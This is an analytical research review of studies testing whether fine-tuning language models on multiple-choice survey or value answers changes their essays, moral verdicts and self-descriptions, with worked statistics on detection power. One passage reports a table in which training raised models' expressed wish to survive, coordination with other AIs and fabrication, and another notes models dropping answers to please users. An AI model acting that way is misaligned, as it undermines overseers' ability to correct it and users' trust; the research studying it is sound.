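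Weeber and colleagues then asked the models for opinionated summaries on four policy issues, and Llama-3.1-70B rated the stance. Most of the models still leaned left, including those trained to the right, so a tester who checked only whether the right-trained models wrote right-wing summaries would have reported a failure. But comparing the models showed an effect. On nearly all the issues, the right-trained models had the lowest left scores and the left-trained models had the highest. Weeber and colleagues say they did this part of the evaluation only on a small scale.

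To measure how far the format alone moves the prose, a tester needs a control model in addition to the two models trained on opposite sides. The control is trained on the same questions in the same format, but with the favoured side chosen at random for each question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts from the original model average 4.0 on a seven-point scale of support for education spending. Texts from the model trained in favour average 5.6, those from the model trained against average 3.4, and the control's average 4.5. Compared with the original model, training in favour seems almost three times as effective as training against. Compared with the control, each moved the average by 1.1 points, and the format alone raised it by 0.5 points.

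A few-shot baseline shows whether the fine-tuning was necessary. The tester puts perhaps ten of the training questions and their pro-spending answers into the original model's prompt and asks for the essay. If its essays shift as far toward favoring spending as the fine-tuned model's do, the training has added little beyond what the model can infer from a few examples.

### How far a stance moved, and how small a change can be seen

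Dierking and colleagues have GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, rate free-form answers on a seven-point scale. Suppose that on such a scale, with 7 as the trained side and 4 as the middle, the average rises from 4.00 before training to 6.09 after it. The largest possible rise was from 4.00 to 7, so the share of the possible shift is

(6.09 − 4.00) / (7 − 4.00) = 2.09 / 3.00 ≈ 0.70, or about 70%.

Shifts in prose and in choices can be compared if each is expressed as a share of the possible rise. If the model's choices of the trained side rose from 50% to 95%, that would be 90% of the possible rise, and the prose would have moved about three-quarters as far.

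Very different models can have the same average rating. If the average is about 6, all the texts could be close to 6, a clear but moderate lean. Or 70% could be at 7 and 30% still at 4, which would mean that training had changed most replies completely and the others not at all. The ratings could even be split between 85% at 7 and 15% at 1. A tester should publish the spread of ratings along with the average.

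Texts may also be unable to reach the top of the scale if the judge hardly ever gives a 7. One remedy is to tell the original model to argue for the trained side as strongly as it can, and to use the judge's average rating of those texts as the maximum. If that average is 6.6, the possible rise is only 2.6 points and the share is 80%.

Jo compared 100 answers per question from the fine-tuned model with 100 from the original model, reading them for general trends. Suppose someone instead counted how many answers in each set of 100 support universal healthcare, and the original model's true rate was 50%. The observed rate for one model would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the difference between the two models' rates would have a standard error √2 times as large, or 7.1 points.

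By the usual convention, a difference counts as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which here requires an observed difference of 1.96 × 7.1, or 13.9 points. A true difference of exactly 13.9 points would pass only half the time, since sampling error would push the observed difference below the line as often as above it. To pass in 80% of repeated experiments, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

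(1.96 + 0.84) × 7.1 ≈ 20 percentage points.

The experiment would be likely to detect a change only if the fine-tuned model supported universal healthcare in about 70% or more of its answers. If the true rate had risen to 60%, the experiment would miss the change about seven times in ten. Reading for general trends is probably less sensitive than counting. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many texts, so detecting a 10-point change takes about 400 texts per model and detecting a 5-point change takes nearly 1,600.

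Judge errors also make differences harder to detect. Suppose a judge sorts texts into two sides and is right 87% of the time on both, roughly the accuracy that Wright and colleagues report. The measured difference will then be 0.87 + 0.87 − 1 = 0.74 times the true one, so a 20-point difference will look like about 15. The true difference would have to be about 27 points to be as detectable as a 20-point difference with an error-free judge.

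Ratings on a scale contain more information than a count of which side each text takes. If ratings vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is a guess, 100 texts per model can detect a change of 0.6 points. About ten texts per model would be enough to detect a rise from 4.00 to 6.09. For an effect that large, it is better to use the remaining samples on more topics and wordings than on more answers to the same prompt, because a hundred answers to one question about healthcare give a good estimate for that question but little information about others. The same applies to training runs. Dierking and colleagues average over twelve, one for each end of six value dimensions.

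### What a stance score leaves out

Judges that choose only between "agrees" and "disagrees" don't measure how strongly a text supports a view. If a model's essays change from grudging to passionate support for school spending, its score stays the same. The GPT-4 judge in Liu, Diab and Fried's study had to choose one of two opposing stances, so it couldn't label a statement balanced or irrelevant. It disagreed with people mostly about statements that had little to do with the stance, or that mentioned both stances and favoured one. Longer and more careful essays are likely to contain more such passages. A classifier that sorts prose into the original survey options also can't record any position the pollster didn't list.

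Distance measures have these limits too. To compare choices with prose, Wright and colleagues calculate the shares of agreement, disagreement and neither in each, add up the absolute differences, and halve the total. If a model agrees 70% of the time on the quiz and disagrees 30%, but in prose agrees 20%, disagrees 50% and takes no side 30%, the distance is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5. Half of its responses in one format would have to change category for the two to match. A distance of zero would mean only that the shares match, and the essays could still rest on arguments that no option mentions.

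An essay can also influence readers through its framing. Two essays in favour of education spending might both score 6, although one treats schools as an investment in economic growth and the other as an obligation to poor children. Readers could draw different conclusions from them about university fees or tax. Two essays that both score 4 might each present three arguments for and three against, but one might choose the weakest objections. A judge that reads one essay at a time cannot easily tell what the essay left out. The resident's letter about her town's federal grant could also mention schools more often without taking a stance on education spending, and a stance score would miss that change.

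Wright and colleagues developed a way to compare the arguments themselves. They collected 156,240 responses to the Political Compass propositions from six models, using 420 prompts that combined different personas and instructions. They split the roughly 70,000 free-form responses into sentences, converted each sentence into 384 numbers representing its meaning, and grouped sentences with similar numbers into clusters of at least ten. They chose the sentence nearest the middle of each cluster to represent it, then used a language model to discard the chosen sentences that gave no reason for a stance. This left 584 recurring justifications, which they call tropes.

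Many of these justifications didn't depend on the persona's politics. On the test's propositions about social values, 32 tropes, including the claim that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances, appeared whether the prompt described a left-wing, mainstream or right-wing person. But on the multiple-choice version, changing the persona in the same way could shift a model's answers considerably. Wright and colleagues conclude that stance labels can hide similarities in what models write.

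The method shows that models with different assigned politics often give the same reasons when they end up on the same side. It can't show that models use one justification on both sides of a question, because it separates supporting from opposing responses before it groups the sentences. It also discards about 95% of all sentences, so it finds stock phrases and misses an argument that a model makes only once. The groups are also sensitive to the grouping algorithm's settings. To use the method on a survey-trained model, a tester would have to pool the texts from before and after training, group them together, and compare how often each model uses each justification. That could pick up a change in the model's reasons even if the average stance had stayed at 4.

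## Does training on multiple-choice answers change a model's free-form opinions?

Two papers from October 2026 report different results. Jo trained a small chat model to reproduce the distribution of Americans' answers to poll questions and found no change in its free-form writing. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, always with the options listed, and found that one of the models then argued for that side in its own words. Jo's free-form test could have detected only a very large change in opinion, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Jo's explanation is that training a model on answer letters should not affect its prose, but in an older experiment it did.

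### A model matched to a divided public

Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on about 1,050 of the 1,506 questions in a version of OpinionQA, tested it on about 226, and used the rest to decide which version of the model to keep. Before training, the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's averaged 0.22 over the whole set. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so most of the improvement carried over to questions the model had never seen. Suh and colleagues had found the same with larger models and a larger training set.

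Jo also tried a much cruder fix. A model computes a raw score for each letter before converting the scores to probabilities. Dividing all the scores by one number, the temperature, makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided without changing the order of the options. Using a single temperature for every question reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, even though the temperature contains no information about any issue. As in the study by Cao and colleagues, part of what the model learned was probably how spread out people's answers tend to be, and it's hard to see how an essay on the death penalty could express that.

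The same doubt applies to Jo's test across topics. Jo sorted a larger collection of Pew questions into eight topics, including religion, gender, politics and Covid, then trained a separate copy of the model on each and tested it on the others. With one exception, training on any topic brought the answers on the other topics closer to the public's. The largest gains were on trust in institutions, after training on politics or Covid, and on the culture around technology, after training on AI and the big technology companies. Jo concludes that gains depend on how closely two topics are related, which fits the largest gains but is a weaker explanation for why nearly every pair improved. A model that had only learned to spread its answers more like a survey sample would also improve almost everywhere, and Jo doesn't report how much of each gain changing the temperature would have produced.

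Jo's free-form test had six prompts besides the questions on the death penalty and universal healthcare, including requests for a joke, a short story and the capital of France. Jo read 100 replies to each from the original and the trained model and found "no discernible difference".

Jo designed these questions to check whether the model could still respond coherently to unrelated requests. The result is informative about that, since the same questions revealed damage in a copy that Jo had trained on short written answers from a game show, which kept stopping its jokes before the punchline. The result is weaker evidence about opinions, because Jo did not count how many replies took each side and the questions covered only two issues. A model this small may also connect the letter it picks to the meaning of the option less firmly than a larger one would, though nobody has tested this.

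The larger problem is that a model matched to a divided public wouldn't take the same stance in every reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the public favours universal healthcare and that half of the original model's replies do. Perfect transfer would raise the share of favourable replies only from 50% to 60%, a change too small to detect reliably with 100 replies from each model. Jo doesn't say how the original model's replies divided, so we can't tell how large a change perfect transfer would have caused.

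### Training toward one end of a value

Dierking and colleagues removed this ambiguity by assigning each model a side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that each describe an everyday situation and offer two actions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them by hand. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions on which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures. The dimensions contrast deferring to a leader with questioning one, personal choice with group loyalty, fixed plans with open ones, competition with care, future rewards with present commitments, and enjoyment with restraint. One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible.

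Each of the twelve copies of the model, one for each end of a dimension, trained on between 219 and 254 questions. The training set included each question with the two actions in both orders, and each copy made three passes through it. In the Llama-3.1 runs, the prompt listed the two actions without letters and asked the model to reply with exactly one of them. The 1,536 held-out questions were all the questions about work or family and a third of those about the other five areas of life.

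After training, the copies picked the trained side on 100% of the held-out questions from familiar areas and 99% of those about work and family. The average before training was 50%, because the two copies for a dimension start from the same model and have opposite targets.

In the free-form test, the model explained its view in a few sentences, and GPT-5.6-Luna, which was told to ignore style, hedging and length, rated the position taken. The model wrote one answer per held-out question, so the twelve copies together produced up to 3,072 default answers at each stage of training. In the table, a score of 7 means full agreement with the trained side, or with the side the prompt requested, and 4 means balance. The last column is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model followed instructions to take either side. Cells are empty where the paper gives the value only in a graph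 or not at all.

| Training steps | Default stance in prose | Prose when told to take the trained side | Prose when told to take the opposite side | Multiple-choice steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 6.53 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 251 | 5.90 | | | |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| End (up to 1,524) | 6.09 | 6.59 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

The default stance moved about 70% of the way from balance to the end of the scale. Its starting value would be 4.00 even if the original model were not neutral, because each copy is scored toward the side it was trained on. For example, if the original model's prose averaged 5 toward personal choice, it would count as 5 for the copy trained toward personal choice and 3 for the copy trained toward group loyalty, which average 4. Any change that training caused in both copies alike cancels out in the same way, so the rise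 to 6.09 can come only from the two copies moving apart. Jo compared one trained model with its original, so such changes would not cancel out there.

Almost three-quarters of the rise happened in the first 48 steps, when a copy had seen at most 48 questions. It can't have learned a side separately for each situation, so it must have picked up something that the questions share. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the training acts on the underlying value. A less interesting possibility is that the option sentences at one end of a dimension share words, such as "own" and "personal" for individual choice, and the model became more likely to use them. The judge also saw the two original actions next to each text, so it could easily place an answer that resembled one of them. It is hard to tell from answers of a few sentences whether the model learned a value or a set of phrases.

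There are other reasons for caution about this result. The instructions before each free-form question were nearly the same as in training. They described the task as a questionnaire about cultural values and asked for the perspective the model would normally take. The replies were thus questionnaire answers without the options, and it's an open question whether the same copies would express the trained value when asked for a letter or an essay. Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4, but they report default ratings in prose only for Llama-3.1. They trained each copy once and report no check of the judge against human raters. The judge's errors would have to be large, and in opposite directions for the two copies, to produce a gap like this one, so I expect the direction of the result to hold under such a check even if the exact figures changed.

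### Prose keeps more flexibility than choices do

Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9% in multiple choice, while the average over both instructions in prose fell only from 6.28 to 5.85. At step 1,314, the copies chose the trained action on almost every question regardless of the instruction. When the same copies were told to write for the opposite side, their answers still leaned toward that side, averaging 4.89.

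Part of the gap comes from how the two scores work. A multiple-choice question counts as steerable only if the model prefers the requested action under both instructions. If the probability of the requested action falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on every question when the instruction goes against the training, steerability drops from 100% to zero, even though the instruction still has considerable influence. The average rating in prose falls gradually instead.

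That average also understates the loss because it combines two very different results. Copies that had to argue for the trained side did slightly better than the original model, while those that had to argue for the opposite side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. GPT-4.1 mini seems to behave similarly. In a fixed sample of 75 answers written for the opposite side, its steerability stayed high through most of training and fell at the last two checkpoints.

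A model can also regain the ability to argue against a trained default while keeping most of that default. Dierking and colleagues trained the finished copies further on questions that described a value and asked which of the two actions matched it. Multiple-choice steerability returned to 95%, and prose steerability reached 6.63, better than the original model's. The default stance in prose fell only from 6.09 to 5.44, so most of the trained lean remained. These averages exclude texts that the judge rejected as malformed, which made up 13% of all texts and 79% of one copy's.

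### Stronger reward training and rejected answers

Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with RLHF on Llama-3.1, using eight values of β, which sets the strength of training pressure. They again trained the model only on multiple-choice answers. At the end of training, its average default rating in prose was 4.42 at a β of 5, 5.50 at 50 and 6.16 at 1,000. It took the trained side on 52%, 90% and 92% of multiple-choice questions, respectively. At the weakest settings, up to a β of 20, the trained models mostly stayed on whichever side the original model favoured. Prose steerability fell at every setting, to between 4.3 and 5.5, and fell most at some of the weakest ones, so the length of training seems to have mattered more than β.

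The judge first decides whether a text is a usable answer. It rejects refusals, empty or garbled text, answers about something else, and generic answers that never engage with the situation. It accepted 93% of the texts at a β of 5, 69% at 10, 86% at 50 and 67% at 1,000, so the share doesn't fall steadily as training gets stronger.

Leaving out a third of the texts affects the comparison. If every rejected text counted as a 4, the three averages would be roughly 4.4, 5.3 and 5.4. Stronger training would still produce a stronger lean, but nearly all of the increase would come by a β of 50. Part of the apparent gain after that could come from rejecting texts that took no clear position. Dierking and colleagues don't report how many texts the judge accepted for the supervised runs, so the 6.09 can't be adjusted the same way.

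They also tested RLHF on conflicting preference data by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. With β at 1,000, models trained on the 75/25 data chose the majority side on 93% of held-out questions, about as often as with unanimous data, and models trained on the 55/45 data chose it on 70%. RLHF thus amplified the majorities, whereas Jo's method aims to preserve the division. The paper reports no prose ratings for these models, so it's unknown whether the amplified majority view appears in their writing.

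### The test on Pew questions stopped at letters

A replication with real survey data could have linked the two studies. Dierking and colleagues took questions from 124 Pew surveys since 2019, reduced the answers to two opposing sides, and kept the questions on which two groups had opposite majorities of more than 65%. Comparing very liberal Democrats with very conservative Republicans gave 719 political questions, and comparing atheists with Protestants gave 97 religious ones. They then trained one copy of the model toward each group's majority answers.

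The untrained model already gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the held-out political questions. After training, the copies gave their own group's answer on 93% of the political questions and 89% of the religious ones, averaged over the two groups. Political steerability fell from 46% to 31%, which is a smaller drop than on CDEval, but it also started much lower. The religious figures are based on 50 held-out questions, so one question moves them by two points.

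All of these numbers come from the probabilities of answer letters. Dierking and colleagues report no prose ratings for the Pew-trained copies. Their evidence that models also write what they were trained to choose comes from situations like planning a trip or disagreeing with a team leader, and they haven't shown the same for abortion, guns or the death penalty.

### Other experiments that compared choices and prose

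An older experiment tests Jo's explanation more directly. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) mainly studied a way to change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state while it writes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on two-option questions. For each of seven behaviours, they trained one copy to output the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and another copy to output the other letter. They then asked the models open questions and had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour each reply showed. Each figure is an average over 50 prompts. The instructions asked for scores from 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1, so GPT-4 evidently gave zeros too.

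| Behaviour | No training | Trained toward it | Trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 3.66 | 0.20 |
| Accepting changes by developers | 2.82 | 6.49 | 1.60 |
| Making up facts | 3.28 | 5.12 | 3.96 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 3.50 | 0.92 |
| Wanting to survive | 4.75 | 8.86 | 0.00 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Refusing requests | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.34 |

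For six of the seven behaviours, the copy trained toward the behaviour showed more of it in prose than the copy trained against it. The differences range from 1.0 for refusing requests to 8.9 for wanting to survive. Training on answer letters can therefore change what a chat model writes, so the fact that Jo trained on letters doesn't by itself explain the null result. Making up facts rose in both copies, which suggests some of that increase came from the training format.

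The exception, telling users what they want to hear, was tested differently. For the other six behaviours, Panickssery and colleagues reused held-out multiple-choice questions with the options removed, as Dierking and colleagues later did. For this one, they wrote new open questions by hand to cover a broader range of situations. Transfer may have failed because these questions were less like the training data. If so, the near-complete transfer in some other rows is partly due to test questions that closely resemble the training data.

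Nearly all of these behaviours concern how an AI system should act. The effect looks weaker on political issues, where the prompts are closer to Jo's, because Weeber and colleagues trained model copies in opposite directions and most of them still wrote left-leaning summaries.

Survey training has also done little for tasks that call for judgement about a culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on World Values Survey answers from ten linguistic and cultural groups, including Arabic, Korean and Turkish. They then asked each copy whether messages were offensive by the standards of a culture. The copies generated their verdicts as text, but the task was still classification, not argument. The average F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for the version without chat training and fell from 30.0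 to 28.0 for the chat version.

Unusable replies also became rarer, dropping from 20% to 15% for the version without chat training and from 21% to 11% for the chat version. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey training made the model better at following instructions but did not necessarily improve its grasp of cultural values. They also found that copies did not tend to do best on the culture they were trained for. This is only weak evidence against a broad transfer of survey values, since a person's answers about family and religion may reveal little about which insults they find offensive.

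Fine-tuning can also make a model's political answers more varied without moving them toward one political side. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), two copies of a model, one trained on coastal and one on southern team preferences, rated nine political items and explained their ratings. The original model usually put over 95% of its probability on a single rating and justified it by saying that an AI has no personal opinions. Both trained copies spread their ratings more widely, in much the same way. The southern copy explained one rating by saying that it opposed gay marriage. Seen alone, that remark could be mistaken for a trained belief, but the two copies' ratings barely differed.

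### Why the two studies disagree

The table compares Jo's free-form test with the supervised runs on Llama-3.1.

| | Jo | Dierking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | Llama-3.1 |
| Training target | Answer letter | Full option sentence |
| One side or distribution | The public's shares for each option | The same end of a value on every question |
| Training questions | About 1,050 on many public issues | 219 to 254 everyday situations for each copy |
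| Issues in the prose test | Death penalty and universal healthcare, plus six unrelated prompts | 1,536 held-out situations |
| Prompt in the prose test | The question alone | Questionnaire instructions and a request for a view in a few sentences |
| Number of texts | 200 on public issues from each model | Up to 3,072 default answers at each stage |
| Scoring | Reading for general trends | Seven-point ratings by GPT-5.6-Luna |
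| Result | No discernible difference | Average moved from 4.00 to 6.09 toward the trained side |

The most important difference seems to be whether the model was trained toward one side or toward a distribution of answers. Every question a copy saw in the CDEval training rewarded the same disposition, so a single general change to the model could lower the loss on all of them. In Jo's data, the majority might favour more spending on one question and less on the next. No single lean would lower the loss on every question, so the model had to learn smaller, more specific adjustments and a general sense of how answers spread. Even if those adjustments affected the model's prose, Jo would have had trouble detecting them by reading 200 texts.

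The choice of target probably matters too, but less. Panickssery and colleagues found transfer after training on answer letters alone, so letters don't prevent transfer, though they may weaken it. Nobody has trained the same model on the same opinions in both formats and compared the prose.

Less is known about the remaining differences. Llama-3.1 is at least eight times as large as Jo's model. Chat models are also trained more to avoid taking a position on the death penalty than on travel plans, so a change in opinion could be harder to see on Jo's topics. The questionnaire instructions before each CDEval situation may also have triggered the trained behavior in a way that Jo's bare questions did not.

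One experiment could separate the main explanations. It would use a single model, such as Llama-3.1, and the 719 political questions from the Pew replication, training on the same 345 that Dierking and colleagues used. Three copies of the model would learn to answer with letters and three with option sentences. In each format, one copy would train toward the liberal group's answers, one toward the conservative group's, and one toward the distribution of answers among the whole public. All six copies and the original model would then answer the other 374 questions without seeing any options, once with the questionnaire instructions and once without.

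If Jo's explanation is right, the liberal and conservative copies will write differently only if they were trained on sentences rather than letters. If one-sidedness is what matters, they will write differently whichever format they were trained on. With one reply to each question and ratings that vary by about 1.5 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two copies. On CDEval, opposite copies ended more than 4 points apart.

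The copies matched to the whole public need a score that compares distributions, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has a suitable method. One model answers an interview question without seeing the options, and a second model assigns each reply to an option. The share of replies for each option can then be compared with the real survey's. The second model agreed with an expert annotator with a kappa of 0.66, lower than that of the judges that only had to identify which side a text took.

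The tester should also collect many replies to each question and choose questions on which the original model's prose is far from public opinion. If the original model's replies already divide the way the public does, even perfect transfer would produce no visible change. Suitable questions should be easy to find if the model's prose leans the same way as its multiple-choice answers, since it chose the liberal group's answer on 82% of the political questions.

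## Does a trained choice reach moral judgements, self-descriptions and advice?

Jo and Dierking and colleagues asked their models for a view. Users more often describe a quarrel and ask who was wrong, or want help with a decision, and a trained opinion could affect those replies even when nobody mentions the issue it concerns. Researchers have tested whether trained answers carry over to verdicts on other people's quarrels and to models' descriptions of themselves, but they have mostly not tested advice.

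### Verdicts on other people's quarrels

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a values questionnaire and then had them judge everyday conflicts. The questionnaire had 594 first-person statements, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten basic values. One achievement statement is about setting high standards and working hard to meet them. The model had to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated its actions, and reply with only the number. The researchers phrased the request in several ways, which gave them 16,000 training examples.

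Nie and colleagues first had each model rate every statement. To build the training set for security, for example, they changed the rating of every security statement to 1 and kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values. They did this for each value with Falcon3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which gave ten trained copies per model. They also trained a control copy on the same prompts with the original ratings.

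On statements kept out of training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points for Falcon, 2.39 for Llama and 2.57 for Qwen. Ratings of the other values moved by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18.

The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at the centre of the conflict and the verdicts that someone who holds that value strongly and someone who holds it weakly would give. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. Someone who puts security first would side with the writer, and someone who doesn't would side with the friend. Two people checked the labels on 290 posts and rated the values 4.10 out of 5 on average and the verdicts 4.38.

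The model chooses among three verdicts: wrong, not wrong and neutral. Nie and colleagues measure how much each verdict's probability changes from the control to the trained copy. Their "probability gain" is the change for the weak-value verdict, minus the change for the strong-value verdict, plus half the change for the remaining one. Suppose that in the loan case the control gives "not wrong" a probability of 0.60, "wrong" 0.30 and "neutral" 0.10, and the copy trained to rate security low gives them 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10. The gain is 0.09 + 0.09, or 18%, although only nine percentage points of probability moved from "not wrong" to "wrong". A complete switch from one verdict to the opposite one would be a gain of 200%.

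| Value rated low in training | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51% | 25.62% | 8.72% |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.66% | 19.21% | 39.58% |
| Power | 243 | −0.87% | 7.43% | 5.35% |
| Security | 500 | 10.64% | 12.35% | 60.66% |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58% | −2.39% | −3.04% |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48% | 9.04% | 13.98% |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.62% | 8.17% | 14.55% |
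| Average, weighted by posts | 2,838 | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |

If all the movement was between opposite verdicts, the averages equal changes in probability of about 2.5, 5 and 9 percentage points. Five of the seven values carried over in all three models, a better result than Adilazuarda and colleagues got when they asked survey-trained models whether messages were offensive. Nie and colleagues had an easier task because they pushed each copy toward one end of one value and tested it on conflicts chosen to depend on that value.

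Qwen's lead comes mostly from security. Without those 500 posts, Qwen averages 9.5% and Llama 10.2%. If most security posts resemble the loan case, where the weak-security verdict blames the writer, a copy that had simply become harsher would also score well on security. Nie and colleagues provide a partial check by also training in the other direction, with the target value's ratings set to 6. Judgements should then have moved the opposite way. Security judgements did so in Llama, but in Qwen and Falcon they moved slightly in the same direction as after the low ratings.

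Upward training generally moved verdicts less than downward training. Averaged over all ten values, it moved them in the intended direction by 0.61% for Falcon, 3.61% for Llama and 2.11% for Qwen, compared with 5.02%, 10.54% and 18.33% for downward training. Nie and colleagues suggest that the models already rated most values highly, so training them toward a target of 6 changed little. That is probably part of the reason, but Qwen's verdicts on self-direction posts moved further after upward training (11.89%) than after downward training (8.72%).

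### Actions and constraints

Conformity is the odd case. The copies learned to rate it lower, by 1.9 to 3.1 points on held-out statements, but their verdicts on conformity posts moved slightly in the opposite direction in every model.

To look for the cause, Nie and colleagues counted two kinds of words in the statements: action words, such as "choose", "pursue" and "improve", and restraint words, such as "follow", "obey" and "maintain". Among the conformity statements, 74.5% contained a restraint word and 20% an action word. For most other values, about half the statements contained an action word and fewer than a fifth a restraint word.

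They then had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as things a person does, while still expressing approval of the same value, and trained new copies of the models. The gain rose from −3.58% to 3.55% in Falcon, from −2.39% to 2.81% in Llama and from −3.04% to 2.03% in Qwen. They also did the reverse for self-direction, benevolence and universalism, which had carried over well. "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel", for example, became a sentence about clear personal goals being important. The gains for these values fell in all three models. Benevolence in Llama fell from 9.04% to 1.32%, and universalism in Qwen fell from 14.55% to −11.76%.

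So two questionnaires can produce the same drop in ratings but different effects outside the questionnaire, and checking survey training only with more survey questions could miss the difference. Wording can't explain everything, though. Security and tradition belong to the same family of values as conformity, and by Nie and colleagues' counts, about 48% of the statements for those two contain a word of restraint. Security still carried over in every model.

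Nie and colleagues also trained copies with DPO, using whole sentences that endorsed or opposed the target value. Average gains were 1.13% for Falcon, −3.59% for Llama and 0.29% for Qwen, far below the gains from training on bare numbers. The comparison adds to Panickssery and colleagues' evidence that training on bare labels can carry over to other tasks. It doesn't show that numbers transfer better than sentences, because the two methods differ in more than the training target.

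A smaller test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the player picks each action from a numbered list. The prompt told the model to complete achievements and collect points. In all three models, copies trained to rate achievement low scored 3 to 10 points lower than the control. Training to rate power low had mixed effects, and in Llama the total for power-seeking acts rose. Nie and colleagues treat the games as secondary evidence. A lower score could also come from playing worse.

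In both tests the model only chose from a fixed set of options. The Reddit results are the probabilities of three verdicts, which the model never had to write out or defend. A shift of a few points usually doesn't change the most likely verdict. A person who posts about a loan wants to know what to say to the friend, and the model's reply could become less sympathetic even if its verdict stayed the same. Nie and colleagues leave open-ended advice, dialogue and long-form text to future work.

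### Asking the model about itself

Researchers can ask a model trained on choices to describe its own tendencies. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risky decisions, and then asked the models about that behaviour with no examples in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one question, about the model's predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and the answer, "Risk-seeking". The training data contained no descriptions of the model as risk-seeking, so this was a kind of response the model had not been trained to give. But the answer is too short to show how the model would argue for a gamble.

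Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for more detail in *Self-Interpretability*. They made up 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute, so a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The character chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices from each character, 5,000 in total, without showing the models the weights.

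After training, the researchers estimated the weights behind each model's new choices. The estimates correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine being Macbeth and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without making a choice. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the untrained models correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people want in a condo doesn't explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights, which is much better than guessing but still rough.

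Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The answers were again numbers, five per character. The preferences were also those of named characters, like the named groups in Suh and colleagues' survey data, so the reports are weak evidence of a model's default stance.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* argues that a model must have some access to its own internal workings for self-description to work. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious about the risk experiment and allow that training a model to take risks may simply also train it to call itself risk-seeking. The difference doesn't matter for the question of transfer, because under both explanations the trained choices have changed what the model writes.

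The effect may not reach far beyond the subject of the training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train models on lottery choices, then gave them a questionnaire about risk in money, health, recreation, ethics and social life. The copy trained to be most risk-seeking scored highest for risk-taking with money, but the training had limited influence on the other subjects. Self-descriptions and choices can also be separate inside a model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) altered models' internal states as they answered, much as Panickssery and colleagues did, using directions derived from the models' own risky choices. As a group, these directions changed the self-reports no more than control directions did. Training may have different effects from this kind of steering.

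Anyone who uses a model's self-description to predict its behaviour should test the two in separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports how often models abandon an answer to please the user. Several models almost never did so when the personality questions and the behaviour test were in the same conversation, but the same models did so 75–100% of the time when the two were in separate conversations.

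### Where measured preferences stop

A preference that shows up reliably in choices can have no effect on other work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven chat models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices with the method from *Utility Engineering*. The rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

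Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The judges could recognise better work, since texts won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt added a plea to make a real effort, and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". Prizes chosen because they would fund something harmful made the texts worse, and those texts won 40.5% of comparisons against texts whose prompt named no prize.

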